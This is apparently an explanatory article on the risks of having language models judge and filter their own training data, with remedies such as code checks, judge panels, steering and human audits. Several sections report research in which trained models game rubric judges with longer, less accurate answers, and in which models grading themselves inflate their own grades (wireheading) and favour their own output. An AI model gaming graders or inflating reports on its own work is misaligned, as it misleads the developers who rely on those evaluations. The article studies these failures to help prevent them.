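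| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | Treats something unstated as if the response had stated it | The user asks which book suits beginners, and the response merely lists a short one first |
| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | Accepts something related but different | The user wants a novel set in the Tang dynasty, and the response offers one set in the Ming |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect general limits of checking against a rubric rather than the weaknesses of one model. That is plausible, though two judges can make the same types of error on different responses. Models also sorted the errors into types, which could have made the mix look more consistent than it was.

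Larger models had the same problem. When the researchers trained the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 against the weak medical judge, the share of wrong credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

#### Satisfying the checklist with worse answers

Problems remained even with a better judge. The panel compared answers from the model trained with the strong medical judge to those from the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

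The panel's ratings without the checklist, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the checklist's weight was for including something in the response, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, average response length rose from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of incorrect claims also increased.

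No human raters compared the two models' answers. When judging without a checklist, the judge was also instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to score conciseness separately, which probably counted against long answers. With HealthBench's more balanced criteria, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. But any checklist filter can have the same problem.

Developers often can't afford to run a panel of three frontier judges throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. They show the model the checklist, let it write a response, and measure how much the response's probability under the model drops when the checklist is removed. This gap should narrow as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In the main runs, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak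 judge's own score kept rising until the end or nearly the end.

### When the model grades itself

In 2024, several teams tried repeated training in which one model both wrote and graded the responses. In an early success, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written responses and examples of grading. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair for DPO, and the resulting model wrote and graded the responses for the next round.

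The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval rose from 9.9% before this preference training to 20.4% after two rounds of it. Its grading also improved, agreeing with human rankings of response pairs 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%. The researchers suggest that grading is itself a task with instructions, so a model that follows instructions better also grades better.

Average response length more than doubled, and GPT-4, which scored AlpacaEval, may favour longer answers, so length may explain some of the improvement. The researchers saw the same trend when they compared responses themselves without knowing which model wrote them, but they used only 50 instructions. Training on preference pairs helped, but adding only highly rated responses to the training data didn't. A filter that feeds only supervised fine-tuning may therefore gain less from self-judging than these results suggest.

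The improvement in grading may not last. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran a similar loop on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a close relative of UltraIF's small judge. This loop was the baseline for a method in which the model also grades its own grading. The baseline's agreement with people rose from 62.8% to 64.1% after two rounds, then fell to 60.2% after the third and was 61.5% after the fourth. These changes are small, but they don't suggest that a model's judgment keeps improving as it trains on its own grades.

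#### More candidates, more overrated winners

A model can also overrate its work without any training. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had models repeatedly criticize and revise their own answers, keeping a revision only if they scored it higher. In one Yoruba-to-English translation test, scores ranged from −25 (very poor) to 0 (perfect). GPT-4 initially scored its translations 8.1 points higher than a human rater did, and 14.6 points higher after ten revisions. The translations had become more fluent but no more accurate.

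Xu and colleagues then tested the selection step used in self-rewarding, in which a model picks its best response from several. They used an automatic quality measure in place of human ratings. LLaMA2-7B overrated its translations by 8.8 points when it wrote one per sentence, by 14.1 when it chose from four candidates, and by 20.9 when it chose from 32.

Much of this increase would occur even with a judge that had no bias towards itself. Choosing the highest-scoring response favours responses the judge has overrated as well as good ones, and having more candidates makes it more likely that one is greatly overrated. The researchers call the gap "self-bias", but they didn't compare it with how the models scored others' work, so it doesn't measure self-preference. A filter that keeps every passing response avoids some of this selection effect because it doesn't look for the highest score.

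Larger models overrated themselves less. Models also improved their translations when the criticism came from a separate system that could see a correct translation, which suggests that their own poor feedback limited them more than an inability to revise.

#### I-SHEEP: filtering round after round

In *I-SHEEP*, the experiment closest to a repeated filter, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a model write 10,000 instructions with responses, score them and discard those below a cutoff. They fine-tuned the original base model on the rest, then used the fine-tuned model to generate and score the next round's data. Starting from the base model each time limits how much damage can accumulate, because errors carry over only through the data.

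The table shows IFEval scores for four sizes of Qwen-1.5.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 15.5 | 16.3 | 13.7 | – | – | – |
| 7B | 28.5 | 30.1 | 29.2 | – | – | – |
| 32B | 33.5 | 36.0 | 36.4 | 33.8 | – | – |
| 72B | 35.7 | 37.3 | 41.2 | 42.1 | 44.6 | 42.3 |

The 72B model gained almost nine points over five rounds. The others gained three points or less before falling back, which could be chance. The researchers stopped each run when scores stagnated or fell, so the table can't show whether longer runs would have collapsed or recovered.

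For the 72B model, scores with and without the self-assessment filter were within a point of each other in the first two rounds. In the third, the model scored about 41 with the filter and 37.5 without it. This fits the idea that the benefit of a useful filter compounds over rounds, but the only evidence is the third-round result.

The model's score also depended on what it assessed. It reached 40.5 by the second round when it judged only how well responses followed the instructions, compared with 36.0 when it judged only their quality. When Liang and colleagues instead kept the text most predictable to the model, by removing anything with a perplexity above 50, the score fell from 36.6 to 33.3 over three rounds, so predictability appears to be a poor substitute for the model's judgment.

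That result is a reason for caution about some of the theory in this field. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives mathematical guarantees for self-rewarding loops. In one setting, the reward is the log-probability that a model assigns to its own response. Training on that reward makes likely responses more likely, so it can't correct the model's confident mistakes.

Some of the damage in I-SHEEP appeared on tests unrelated to instruction following. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, the 7B model fell from 51.0 before training to 45.8, 42.8 and 40.5 in successive rounds. The 1.8B model fell from 31.2 to 12.5. The 72B model improved from 58.1 to 70.0, but it did as well when trained on unfiltered data. Fine-tuning may have changed how the smaller models answered as well as what they knew. A developer who tracked only IFEval would have missed the decline. Liang and colleagues acknowledge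 that strict filtering can't remove every error.

#### When the grade is the reward

Self-grading is most dangerous when training can change the grade directly. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions and grade their own answers. The grade was the reward in one condition, while in another the models still graded themselves but an outside measure set the reward.

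When Llama's reward was the grade it gave its own summaries, it learned to give nearly perfect grades, while the summaries' measured accuracy was about 0.05. With an outside reward, accuracy was about 0.20. The average gap between grade and accuracy reached 0.92 on summaries but 0.20 on deciding whether a film review was positive, where the right answer is clearer. The gap on summaries is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers measured accuracy by word overlap with a reference summary, which is low for many good summaries.

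A one-pass filter doesn't have this problem, because the developer trains on the responses, not the verdicts. UltraIF's three rounds of preference training don't reward the verdicts either. The risk returns if each new model becomes the next judge, since training may then change which responses the judge accepts. Africa and Ting found that models still overrated their own summaries when the grade had no effect on the reward, so separating the grade from the reward removes the incentive to inflate grades but not the ordinary leniency.

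#### Newer loops with outside checks

Later systems try to correct the judge using evidence other than its own judgments. Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025), an open-weight model, describes a self-critique reward for open-ended requests, in which the model compares pairs of its own responses against written rubrics. During training, results from tasks with checkable answers keep updating the model's judgment, though practice on mathematics and code may not correct a misunderstanding of Shakespeare's tone.

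Two methods from October 2026, both for AI agents, focus on the judging standard. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests its reward against counterexamples before use, checks that each repaired version still handles the earlier cases, and then freezes the reward while the agent uses it. Freezing stops the standard from drifting but preserves any mistake the counterexamples missed.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps changing the criteria. It compares failed and successful runs, replaces criteria that flag nearly every run, and writes new ones for failures that no criterion caught. That could expose a shared misunderstanding, but only if something other than the judge identifies the failed runs. A self-judging filter for writing tasks usually has no such independent check.

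More data won't necessarily make up for a bad judge. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Ratchet, a system that uses a judge to decide which of an agent's skills to retire. Once the judge wrongly approves too many results, collecting more results no longer makes these decisions reliable.

### How the final test can hide the damage

If a benchmark's judge makes the same mistakes as the filter, the benchmark can show an improvement even when the filter has made the trained model worse.

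Suppose a model meets 70% of constraints both before and after training, and the benchmark's judge passes 95% of those it meets. Before training, the model's failures are mostly slips, and the judge passes 20% of them. Training on filtered data removes many slips but teaches the model mistakes the judge tends to miss, so the judge now passes 60% of its failures. The model's score rises from 72.5% to 84.5%, even though it meets no more constraints than before.

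In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem, in which a judge favours models trained on data that it or a related model generated. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of responses, then had the three models that wrote the responses compare the fine-tuned copies, or "students".

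The preference leakage score measures the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 20% higher than that. The final score averages this percentage with the one calculated the same way for Gemini and its own student.

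| Judges and their students | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large for two of the three pairs and almost absent for the third. Both large effects involve Gemini, so the problem may depend heavily on the models. GPT-4o and Llama may also have such similar preferences that comparing them shows little difference, in which case the score would miss a bias they share.

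Using another model from the final judge's family reduced the effect but didn't remove it. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score on Mistral fell from 23.6% when the same models were used to 8.9% with closely related models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, and 2.8% with more distantly related ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Leakage also depended on how the models contributed to the data. In a DPO experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini chose between pairs of responses instead of writing the training examples, which is closer to what a filter's judge does, and the score was only 5.2%. This suggests that most of the leakage comes from imitating a model's writing rather than from its choices, though a self-judging pipeline has both sources because the same model writes and selects the responses.

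The judges could hardly recognize their students' writing, with accuracy from 30% to 53%. Yet a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students wrote a response was right 82% of the time. In a later version of the test, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove their style, and the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges therefore seem to respond to familiar style even when they can't identify its source.

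These experiments measured overall preference rather than yes/no verdicts on constraints, so the effect on a checklist benchmark could be smaller. The bias was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. The risk is greatest for constraints such as tone and style, where developers rely on a model to judge both the training data and the final test.

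## What reduces the risk, and at what cost?

A developer can replace the judge with code, use other judges, alter the judge, disguise the responses or have people check a sample. These remedies address different problems, and no automatic one reliably removes a misunderstanding that the generator and the judge share.

| Remedy | Ordinary judging error | Self-preference | Shared misunderstanding | Main cost |
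|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code checks | Large reduction where code can decide | Removes it | Helps only if the code's author understands the constraint | Loses constraints that code can't check |
| A judge from another family | Depends on the judge | Mostly removes it | Helps sometimes | Running a second model |
| Several judges | Small reduction | Reduces it | Helps sometimes | More calls, and more good responses rejected |
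| Altering the judge's internal activity | Can make it worse | Unclear | No effect expected | Access to the model's internals |
| Disguising the author | Little change | Small reduction | None | An extra call per response |
| Human audit | Measures it | Measures it | Can reveal it | Thousands of human checks |

### Letting code decide

AutoIF, the code-based method that An and colleagues compared with UltraIF, comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, have a language model write both the constraints and the programs that check them:

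1. People write a small set of instructions with one constraint each, such as answering in words that begin with B. The model rewrites these into many more.
2. For each instruction, the model writes several Python functions that check a response, along with test cases for those functions.
3. A computer runs every function on every test case. The pipeline discards functions that don't run or that fail at least half of the test cases. It also discards test cases that at least half of the functions get wrong.
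4. The model translates each remaining function back into an instruction. A separate classifier compares this with the original, and the pipeline discards the instruction if the two contradict each other.
5. The pipeline attaches the remaining instructions to real user requests. The model writes several responses to each, and the pipeline keeps those that pass more than half of the functions.
6. The model scores how well the instruction, request and response fit together, from 1 to 10. The pipeline drops anything below 8, such as a request for a news article in two words.

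For example, one instruction requires a response of under 20 characters to a question about whether the model is familiar with OET, an English test. "Yes." passes, and "Yes, I'm familiar with OET." fails. Responses that fail every function can be used as the rejected response in a preference pair.

Large models improved by training on data they had written and checked this way. LLaMA3-70B-Instruct's score for meeting every constraint on IFEval rose from 77.8 to 80.2, and its FollowBench score rose from 60.9 to 66.5. Qwen2-72B-Instruct gained 3.1 points on IFEval and 4.6 on FollowBench. The FollowBench gains suggest that some of the benefit extends to constraints that simple code can't check.

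The quality checks contributed only part of this gain. When Dong and colleagues removed all of them, a 7B model lost 2.2 points on IFEval and 2.6 on FollowBench. The checks also discard most of the data. LLaMA3-70B produced 85,000 examples before quality control. Of these, 15,000 remained for fine-tuning and 6,000 for preference training.

The main limitation of code is that it can check only some constraints. AutoIF is designed to discard instructions that code can't check, which would include the first half of Dong and colleagues' own example, "in Shakespearean style, no more than 50 tokens".

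A function that tests a poor substitute for the constraint could also get through. Suppose the model writes one that looks for "thou" and "forsooth", and writes test cases based on the same idea. The function would pass its tests, and its back-translation, "use words such as thou", wouldn't contradict the original instruction. The filter would then accept modern sentences with a few old words added.

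A developer can avoid some of these problems by checking lengths and required phrases with code and using a judge model for tone. When a program is reliable, its result should be final. Viswanathan and colleagues' method instead averages the program's result with the judge's score.

### When the code shares the mistake

Running a program prevents slips such as miscounting, but it doesn't show that the program checks the right thing. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, trained a small Qwen model to misread "at most" as "less than". Asked how many of the numbers 2, 5 and 7 are at most 5, a model with this misreading would answer one instead of two.

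The model then wrote its own counting tasks and a program to solve each one. The program's output became the answer key, and the model trained on its own solutions that matched the key. In the first round, the key was based on the misreading in all 431 tasks the researchers could check. After three rounds, the model gave the right answer in at most 3% of its attempts at test questions where the two readings differ.

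The results improved when the original model, which didn't have the misreading, wrote the programs for the answer key. After three rounds, the trained model was right in 23% to 58% of its attempts, depending on the run. One run continued for six rounds and reached 88%.

The first result was almost guaranteed, because Chauhan and colleagues had also trained the model to write programs containing the misreading. The second result is a best case, because they knew the other model didn't share the misreading, and a developer choosing a second model usually can't know that.

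Even a correct check may not teach the model much. The researchers also trained the model to count positions from zero, so that it gave the second-smallest number when asked for the smallest. It made this mistake in nearly every attempt, which left almost no correct solutions to train on, and in one run the error rate had barely changed after six rounds. Similarly, a correct filter would keep faulty responses out of the dataset, but few good ones would be left if the model nearly always made the same mistake.

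Fixing "at most" also led to a new mistake. When the limit wasn't in the list, the model increasingly counted the next number above it, such as counting 7 among the numbers that are at most 6. After three rounds, it counted too many numbers in 18% to 38% of its attempts at such questions. A test that covered only the original mistake would have missed this.

Writing the check before the response is a partial safeguard that adds almost no work. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), five models wrote tests for programming tasks. Tests written from the task description before any code caught about 25% of faults, while tests written after the same model's faulty code caught about 14%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't remove the difference.

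Both rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that were hard to detect. UltraIF already writes its evaluation questions before the responses, but a judge that sees the response before deciding what "Shakespeare's tone" means could still adapt its standard to that response.

### A different judge, or several

A judge from another model family can't favour its own output, but it may be less accurate than the generator. Kim and colleagues tested judges that compared each answer with their own, and found that these judges underrated models more accurate than themselves. A developer who replaces a strong self-judging model with a weaker one from another family may therefore remove a small bias but introduce many ordinary errors. Training a judge on human labels can reduce those errors, but He and colleagues needed thousands of expert-checked examples to match an existing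 reasoning model.

Using several judges became popular after *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) tested a panel of three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each model decided whether an answer matched a reference answer, and the researchers combined the verdicts. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. The panel also cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo.

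But GPT-4 was an unusually weak comparison. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725, and Claude 3 Haiku alone reached 0.749. On another set of questions, Haiku did slightly better than the panel. The results on self-preference are more useful. On one dataset, each panel member overrated its own model's answers most, while the panel's scores deviated from human scores more evenly across models.

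Later tests found that large panels provide much less independent evidence than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately

number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors).

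With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

The panel rarely did better than its best member:

| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

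On MNLI, the panel was wrong on 9.1% of the items where all nine judges agreed. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of them. Many of the items are ambiguous to people, but on the clearest ones the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Judges from the same model family had only slightly more similar errors than judges from different families, and the pair with the most similar errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

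Adding more judges helps very little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth about two independent votes on similar tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten open models was worth 3.5 independent judges. Li, Yu and Li also replaced one or two strong but redundant members of a smaller panel with weaker, less similar models. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, but finding the replacements required human labels.

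A filter can still benefit from a second judge if it keeps only responses that both judges pass. The table extends the earlier example, in which a generator meets each of four constraints 90% of the time. Each judge passes 95% of met constraints and 20% of unmet ones. The last row assumes that the correlation Kohli measured applies to both kinds of error.

| Filter | False-acceptance rate | Purity | Responses that pass |
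|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 91% | 59% |
| Two judges with independent errors | 4% | 98% | 44% |
| Two judges with errors correlated at 0.39 | 10% | 95% | 50% |

The second judge cuts the share of faulty responses from 9% to 5%, even though correlation between the judges' errors removes almost half of the improvement in purity. The developer has to run both judges and generate about 18% more responses to get the same amount of data. If both judges get a constraint wrong, the second one doesn't help with that constraint. Pombal and colleagues' committee likewise reduced self-preference on code but didn't eliminate it.

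The cost of judging depends heavily on the model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. Jev judged about 5,000 criteria for $0.063. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 29 times as much, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 325 times as much. At those prices, a million verdicts on texts of similar length would cost about $13 with Jev, $365 with Luna and $4,100 with Gemini.

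A developer can save money by combining judges in a cascade, which keeps a cheap judge's high-confidence answers and sends the remaining questions to a more expensive judge. On most of the nine test sets, a cascade could match the best language-model judge for less than half the cost. But it beat the best single judge by at most two percentage points in the main tests, partly because the judges tended to make the same mistakes, which a cascade does little to correct.

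### Altering the judge's internal activity

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Researchers record the model's internal activity when it behaves as they want and when it doesn't, then calculate the average difference. They add that difference to the model's internal activity while it runs, which pushes it towards the behaviour they want.

Barzdukas and colleagues used this adjustment to make LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small judge in UltraIF, favour its own news summaries less. The model chose between its own summaries and GPT-3.5's, and a panel of three other models decided which were better. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the judge with DPO and using optimization to find the adjustment.

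| Method | Unjustified votes for itself reversed | Justified votes for itself reversed | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with the average difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering with an optimized adjustment | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Fine-tuning corrected fewer unjustified votes than steering but did much less damage. A prompt warning the judge about self-preference corrected none of the unjustified votes.

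Even the 97% figure is doubtful. People who checked the panel's decisions agreed with 80.2% of them overall, but with only 43.8% of the decisions that Llama's vote was unjustified. Many of the corrections may therefore have replaced a reasonable vote with a worse one.

Steering also requires a developer to know which judge is biased. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control for hard questions, the ranking of judges changed considerably. On programming problems, Qwen2.5-72B went from one of the least biased judges to the most biased.

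The method works only on models whose internal activity the developer can access. Barzdukas and colleagues tested it only on choices between two summaries. In a filter, the judge evaluates each response on its own, so the same adjustment might make it stricter or more lenient with all responses, whichever model wrote them.

### Disguising the author

If a judge favours text it recognizes, rewriting the text might reduce this bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each judge compared its own answer and explanation with another model's. They focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

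In the first test, a separate model replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. This made judges less likely to recognize their own answers and more likely to choose the correct one. Kimi-K2's accuracy on these cases rose from 28.8% to 32.2%, and Mistral Small's from 26.8% to 33.5%. Both still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

The improvement probably didn't come from making the explanations worse. Thirty people compared original and edited versions without knowing which was which, and found no difference in quality. The edits also affected judges much less when they assessed other models' answers. When Mahbub and Feng included cases where the judge's own answer was right, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by almost 3% for DeepSeek-V3.

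The researchers also tried a more thorough disguise, in which each judge paraphrased the competing answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Judges then favoured their own wrong answers more than before. With style no longer a clue, they seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with. Disguising the author can therefore reduce the effect of familiar wording, but it does not help when the judge and the author share a misunderstanding.

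With constraint filters, rewriting can also change whether a response meets the constraint. Replacing "thou" with "you" makes a response sound less like Shakespeare, and a synonym can introduce a forbidden letter. The developer would have to judge the edited copy and train on the original, without being sure that the verdict applied to it. The benefit may be small too, because self-preference appears to be weaker with yes/no questions than with comparisons.

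### Auditing a filter with people

An audit doesn't correct the judge, but it can show a developer which of the three problems a filter has. A suitable protocol would be:

1. Before filtering, draw a random set of instructions. Collect a response to each from the generator and another from an unrelated model of similar ability.
2. Have people mark each constraint as met or unmet, without seeing who wrote the response or what the judge decided. Two people should label each response separately, and a third should settle disagreements. They should also note any constraint that the checklist leaves out.
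3. Run the judge on all the responses, with the same prompt and settings as in the filter.
4. Calculate the judge's false-acceptance rate separately for each of the two models' responses.
5. Separately, draw a random sample of accepted responses from the finished dataset and have people check every constraint, to measure purity.

If both false-acceptance rates are high, the judge is too lenient or misapplies a constraint. Sorting the failures by constraint can help show which. A judge that catches most failures but accepts nearly every response that fails a tone constraint, whichever model wrote it, probably applies the wrong criteria for that tone. A higher rate on the generator's failures suggests self-preference if the gap remains among failures of the same type and similar difficulty.

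#### How many failures to label

The number of labelled failures needed to estimate a false-acceptance rate is approximately

1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin².

The figure 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a rate of about 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, the calculation is

3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 384.

If 10% of constraints are unmet, people have to check about 3,840 constraints to find 384 failures, or about 7,680 to cover both models. Having two people check each constraint doubles that to about 15,360 checks. At a dollar per check, in line with Lambert's estimate for human preference judgments, the labelling would cost about $15,000.

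An audit with 384 failures from each model is still too small to detect moderate self-preference reliably. If the judge passes 15% of the generator's failures and 10% of the other model's, the audit would detect the difference only a little more than half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 680 failures from each model. Several failures on the same instruction also provide less evidence than the same number spread across different instructions.

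If, as a shortcut, people checked only the likely failures picked out by a second judge, they would not see failures that both judges miss. The measured false-acceptance rate would then be too low, and the audit would overlook the misunderstandings it is supposed to find.

Another option is to edit correct responses so that they break one constraint. These known failures take little work to make and show whether the judge catches obvious mistakes, but they may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the developer should report results on them separately. Having the generator write them is also risky. Chauhan and colleagues asked their model with the "at most" misreading for a kind of test case it had been leaving out, and it produced none in 2,061 tasks. The original model included that case in 27% of its tasks.

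#### Why accepted responses aren't enough

It is tempting to check only accepted responses, because those are what the developer trains on. This measures purity, but it can't measure self-preference because it leaves out the failures that the judge caught. In this example, the judge passes every met constraint:

| | Generator | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints met | 900 | 750 |
| Constraints unmet | 100 | 250 |
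| Unmet constraints the judge passes | 36 | 30 |
| Share of passed constraints that are unmet | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| False-acceptance rate | 36% | 12% |

The judge is three times as likely to pass the generator's failures as the other model's. An audit of the responses that passed would not reveal this, because it would find the same share of mistakes for both models. The other model makes more mistakes, but the judge catches far more of them.

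A purity audit takes far fewer checks than comparing the two false-acceptance rates. If about 10% of accepted responses are faulty, checking 384 accepted responses estimates purity to within 3 percentage points. With four constraints per response, that takes about 1,540 checks, a fifth as many as the comparison. A developer with a small budget could start with the audit and look for the cause only if purity is too low.
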